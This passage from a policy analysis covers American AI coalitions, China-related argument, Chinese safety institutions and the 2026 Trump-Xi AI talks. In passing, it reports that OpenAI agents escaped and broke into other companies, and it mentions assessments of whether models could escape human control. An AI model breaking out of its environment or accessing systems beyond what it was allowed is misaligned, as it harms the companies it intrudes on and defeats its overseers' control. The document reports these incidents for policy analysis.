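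Allies can agree on an event much more easily than on a bill. Sanders said he would introduce a ban on superintelligence the following week with Representative Greg Casar that would include prison sentences of up to 20 years. In May, Bannon had asked only for government testing and approval. No ban had become law by early December, so the alliance between Sanders and Bannon had not yet faced the compromises that stalled the Senate talks.

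Other conservatives also attacked AI without mentioning the race with China. On September 9, Joe Allen debated the investor Joe Lonsdale before a hard-right audience in Dallas. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) quotes Allen describing AI agents as "algorithmic immigrants" that had already broken out and invaded other companies. He was describing the same incidents that alarmed Amodei, but in terms of immigration, which his audience already cared about.

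### Which alliances held

The table classifies six alliances by the main reason their members gave for working together. An alliance "held" if its members still supported the same goal after the change.

| Alliance | Main ground | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China hawks and safety groups, for chip limits | China | Held, but failed to stop the H200 sales |
| China hawks and the Trump administration, for chip limits | China | Split in December 2025 |
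| Leading developers and the White House, for rapid development | China | Split in September 2026 |
| Sanders and Bannon, for human control of AI | Power of technology companies | Held despite opposite views on China |
| Safety, consumer and family groups, for binding standards | Incidents and distrust of companies | Held |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, for a federal safety law | Catastrophic risks | Stalled in September 2026 |

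Alliances built on the China argument held slightly less often than the others (one of three, compared with two of three). This is probably because people who want to beat China can still disagree about how to do it. Hawks and safety groups stayed together on chips because they also agreed that China should have less computing power. Hawks and the White House shared the larger goal, but that did not keep them together once Trump decided that selling chips would serve it.

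The coalition against the moratorium on state AI laws formed for reasons other than China, and it also stayed together long enough to win a vote. Sanders and Bannon have stayed allied too, but this has been easier because nobody has yet asked them to agree on a single China policy.

Six alliances are far too few to establish a pattern. If chance had decided which three of the six held, the China-based group would have done at least this badly half the time. The cases are also not independent, because safety organizations belong to several of the alliances. The result depends on how the alliances are classified, too. OpenAI had commercial reasons to oppose state laws, so the alliance between developers and the White House may have depended more on commercial interests than on competition with China. If that alliance were moved to the other group, exactly half the alliances in each group would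 have held.

The September test also favored people who already feared escaped agents or powerful companies, because both were in the news. If Chinese spies stole a frontier model, the China argument might instead unite hawks, safety groups and the White House behind mandatory security rules.

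## Whether talk of a race prevents agreements with China

Amodei's plan for a slower pace, Beall's verified deal and the treaty that PauseAI wants all need China's government to agree to something. Critics of race talk think it makes such agreements harder to reach, for three reasons:

- Both governments come to expect bad faith. A Chinese official who has heard that America means to dominate the world through AI may take an American proposal for restraint as a trick to keep China behind.
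- Safety advocates in China lose arguments, because their opponents can reply that the Americans are speeding up.
- Cooperation looks disloyal in America, so politicians and researchers who might support an agreement stay away from it.

Some people who want America to compete hard with China expect this to help diplomacy. Aschenbrenner suggested offering China a deal once America was clearly going to win, and Anthropic expects safety talks to go best when America has a large lead. They reason that a government gains more from ending a race it expects to lose, and that chip controls make it harder to stay in the race. But a government that is far behind may also refuse any deal that would keep it behind.

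### Safety advocates in China

Most of the evidence that race talk hurts Chinese safety advocates comes from one conversation. Samm Sacks, the China specialist at New America (not David Sacks, Trump's adviser), was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the White House released America's AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting there brought up the plan's first line, that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and said this made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for guardrails.

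This is a secondhand anecdote about one unnamed person. Someone losing an argument in Beijing may also find it convenient to blame Washington, especially when talking to an American. The complaint is still plausible, but Chinese advocates seem to have gained ground after July 2025, when the complaint implies they should have struggled.

In February 2025, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside an AI summit in Paris, describing it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s. AI safety gained standing in China in 2023, when leading Chinese figures took part in Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park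 and signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. After Britain and America set up their institutes, Chinese experts with foreign contacts developed a body that could deal with those institutes.

CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups within the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Its main job is to represent China abroad. Some of its members test models, for example to check whether a model would help a user make dangerous chemicals, but CnAISDA does not run tests itself.

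Singer and colleagues think that the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a role in international discussions, and that economic growth remained its priority. The obstacles they name to working with Americans are hawkish attitudes in both countries, doubts about the future of the American testing office, and the Trump administration's preference for talking about AI's opportunities.

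This history partly supports the critics. Chinese advocates gained influence through meetings and joint statements with foreigners, so they would lose a good deal if hostility ended such contact. But they still launched CnAISDA more than two years after America restricted chip sales to China, and only weeks after Alexandr Wang's newspaper advertisement about an "AI War".

Chinese developers' safety practices changed more in 2026. The Bloomberg opinion column *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 15, 2026. Developers had published a safety report with only 3.6% of them, or about 31. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes outside evaluations of severe risks, which no major Chinese AI company had done before. DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro model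 could escape human control. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.

In September, Beijing also added loss of control over AI to the risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework, a policy document, and officials have since announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said that making recursive self-improvement safe would take international cooperation. Researchers at a Shanghai laboratory tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to loss of control.

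Some of this may have little to do with safety. Alibaba's decision to keep its most powerful model closed, for instance, could also help sales. Thorbecke notes that Chinese officials still publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering, and she doubts that the recent changes will be enough. Still, the changes came in a year when American officials talked constantly about winning. That talk did not silence Chinese advocates, though they might have achieved more without it. Thorbecke thinks some of the pressure on Chinese companies came from debates abroad about existential risk, so American warnings about AI, unlike the talk of winning, may have helped the advocates.

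### The attacks on Sanders

Transformer also reports an example of cooperation looking disloyal. In 2026, before the US and Chinese governments had begun official talks on AI, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on AI rules. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, chief executive of the American Edge Project, said that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centers, and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard.

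These attacks show that opponents will use contact with Chinese scientists against a politician, but not that this works. Sanders was still asking for a treaty with Xi in September, when he shared a stage with Steve Bannon. He also had less to lose than most people. A Republican facing a primary challenge, or a researcher who needs a security clearance, might turn down such a panel without anyone hearing about it. The attacks on Sanders are only a second anecdote, and measuring how often people avoid such contact would require asking congressional offices and laboratories which meetings they had avoided and why.

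Bessent's later conduct counts against the claim. Within months of his post, he was leading the American side in AI safety talks with China.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

China and the United States held their first official dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng on September 20. Bessent told CNBC that he wanted the two sides to reach a common view of the main risks, including agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* from the Hong Kong financial news service now財經.

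Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and the two governments announced two agreements on AI. They established a dialogue on its risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Trump dislikes the term "AI" and has renamed the technology "Super Intelligence", so the American wording does not limit the dialogue to systems far more capable than people.

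The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. It isn't clear whether the US would have to tell China if OpenAI's agents again broke into another American company, as they did in July.

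On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But the dialogue included no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This second statement is narrower, since it covers only major actions. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

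The Chinese account gives even less detail. Thorbecke quotes the only line about AI in China's official summary, which says the countries should communicate, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". The line does not mention military decisions, so the public evidence for that agreement is mainly Bessent's word. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

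It is unclear whether the second round of the official dialogue took place in November. The White House had promised one "by November", and Bessent had said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen. The presidents discussed AI there, but accounts of their meeting do not describe a separate session between Bessent and He. On December 1, Thorbecke wrote only that safety talks "were supposed to take place" alongside the summit.

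| Meeting | Agreed on AI | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing signed | Everything |
| Washington, September | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | Which incidents to report, and what follows a report |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions, by Bessent's account | Which decisions count, and how either side could check |

None of the meetings produced a binding rule for developers, a limit on training or release, or a right to inspect the other country's laboratories.

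### What the meetings say about race talk

Governments can cooperate on AI while talking about a race, contrary to the strong version of the critics' claim. On September 13, Trump said "Whoever wins AI wins". A week later, his Treasury secretary was discussing escaped AI agents with China's vice premier. American officials had also talked about winning in May, so race talk cannot explain why the leaders signed nothing in Beijing that month but agreed on a dialogue four months later.

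The summer's incidents are a better explanation. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September meeting. Trade may also have helped, since both governments wanted to keep their truce and an AI dialogue was an easy way to show that relations were improving.

The idea that a visible American lead makes China willing to negotiate does not fit these events any better. Talks began within months of Kimi K3's release, when the lead looked small. The effect of chip controls is harder to judge. Trump had opened sales of the H200 in December 2025, but Stan reports that the licensed chips were still not reaching China in September, so China remained under pressure in practice. The Commerce Department tightened controls again around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still met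 Trump. Pressure evidently did not prevent talks, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that it caused them.

A weaker version of the critics' claim holds up better. The two governments agreed to things that would not require either to slow down. When the leaders met in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had given much the same reason in May for refusing to sign the testing order. Competition with China thus seems to have limited what he would offer, though it did not keep him from talking. He might have refused anyway, since he had called the issue a "hoax" that month.

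*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bessent described the military understanding as having "nothing to do with competition". Setting competition aside is a sensible way to negotiate with a rival. Neither country gains much if the other's AI starts a war by accident, so they can discuss that danger while competing over everything else. The same is true of warnings about escaped agents. But negotiators cannot set competition aside when they discuss a slowdown, because the countries are competing over the pace of development. The agreements of 2026 are therefore weak evidence that a slowdown is possible, though the dialogue gives officials a place to raise it.

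### If China became a partner

Under a more demanding agreement, both governments would require the same tests before release, share their testing methods and have some way to check on each other. If the dialogue led to such an agreement, the reasons people have given so far suggest that some Americans who now support safety measures would withdraw their support, and some opponents would lose their best argument.

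Safety groups that fear loss of control would still support joint testing, since an escaped Chinese system would endanger them as much as an American one. PauseAI would consider joint testing inadequate, but a step toward the treaty it wants. Anthropic's position would depend on what Beijing wanted in return. If Beijing asked for advanced chips, Anthropic would have to choose between coordination and export controls, while PauseAI might support trading the chips for a real pause. Such an offer could also end the alliance between hawks and safety groups on chip limits.

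The hawks would divide. Beall has already said he could accept a verified deal on superintelligence. Hawks who support testing because they fear Chinese attacks would probably still want American models tested, but many would object to sharing the methods, because a rival could use a detailed test of whether a model can break into a power grid to learn which skills to train. They would have similar doubts about the incident channel, because an honest alert would reveal that an American laboratory had lost control of a system, and perhaps also reveal what the system could do.

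The America First Policy Institute wants talks with China that would keep dangerous AI from being used against Americans, so it could support talks and still oppose joint standards. Bannon would be harder to keep in a coalition because he wants to "quarantine" the American industry from the Chinese Communist Party. He would presumably reject a partnership but still demand government tests at home.

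Conservatives who support AI rules for the sake of children or the states would have little reason to change their minds, because they didn't adopt those views because of China. Polls offer only limited evidence about Republican voters. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, more of them supported than opposed shared international standards, but the survey had no question about standards that China had agreed to.

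If an agreement bound China too, deregulatory advocates such as Speaker Johnson could no longer argue that rules would bind only America and make it fall behind. Libertarians, and probably David Sacks, would still object to the rules themselves. Others could claim that China was cheating, and nobody could disprove this without inspections.

Safety groups that had won support by warning about stolen models and escaped AI agents could use the same argument for a joint agreement with China. But a group that had persuaded a senator to vote for testing in order to beat China would have to explain why America should now share its testing methods with Beijing.
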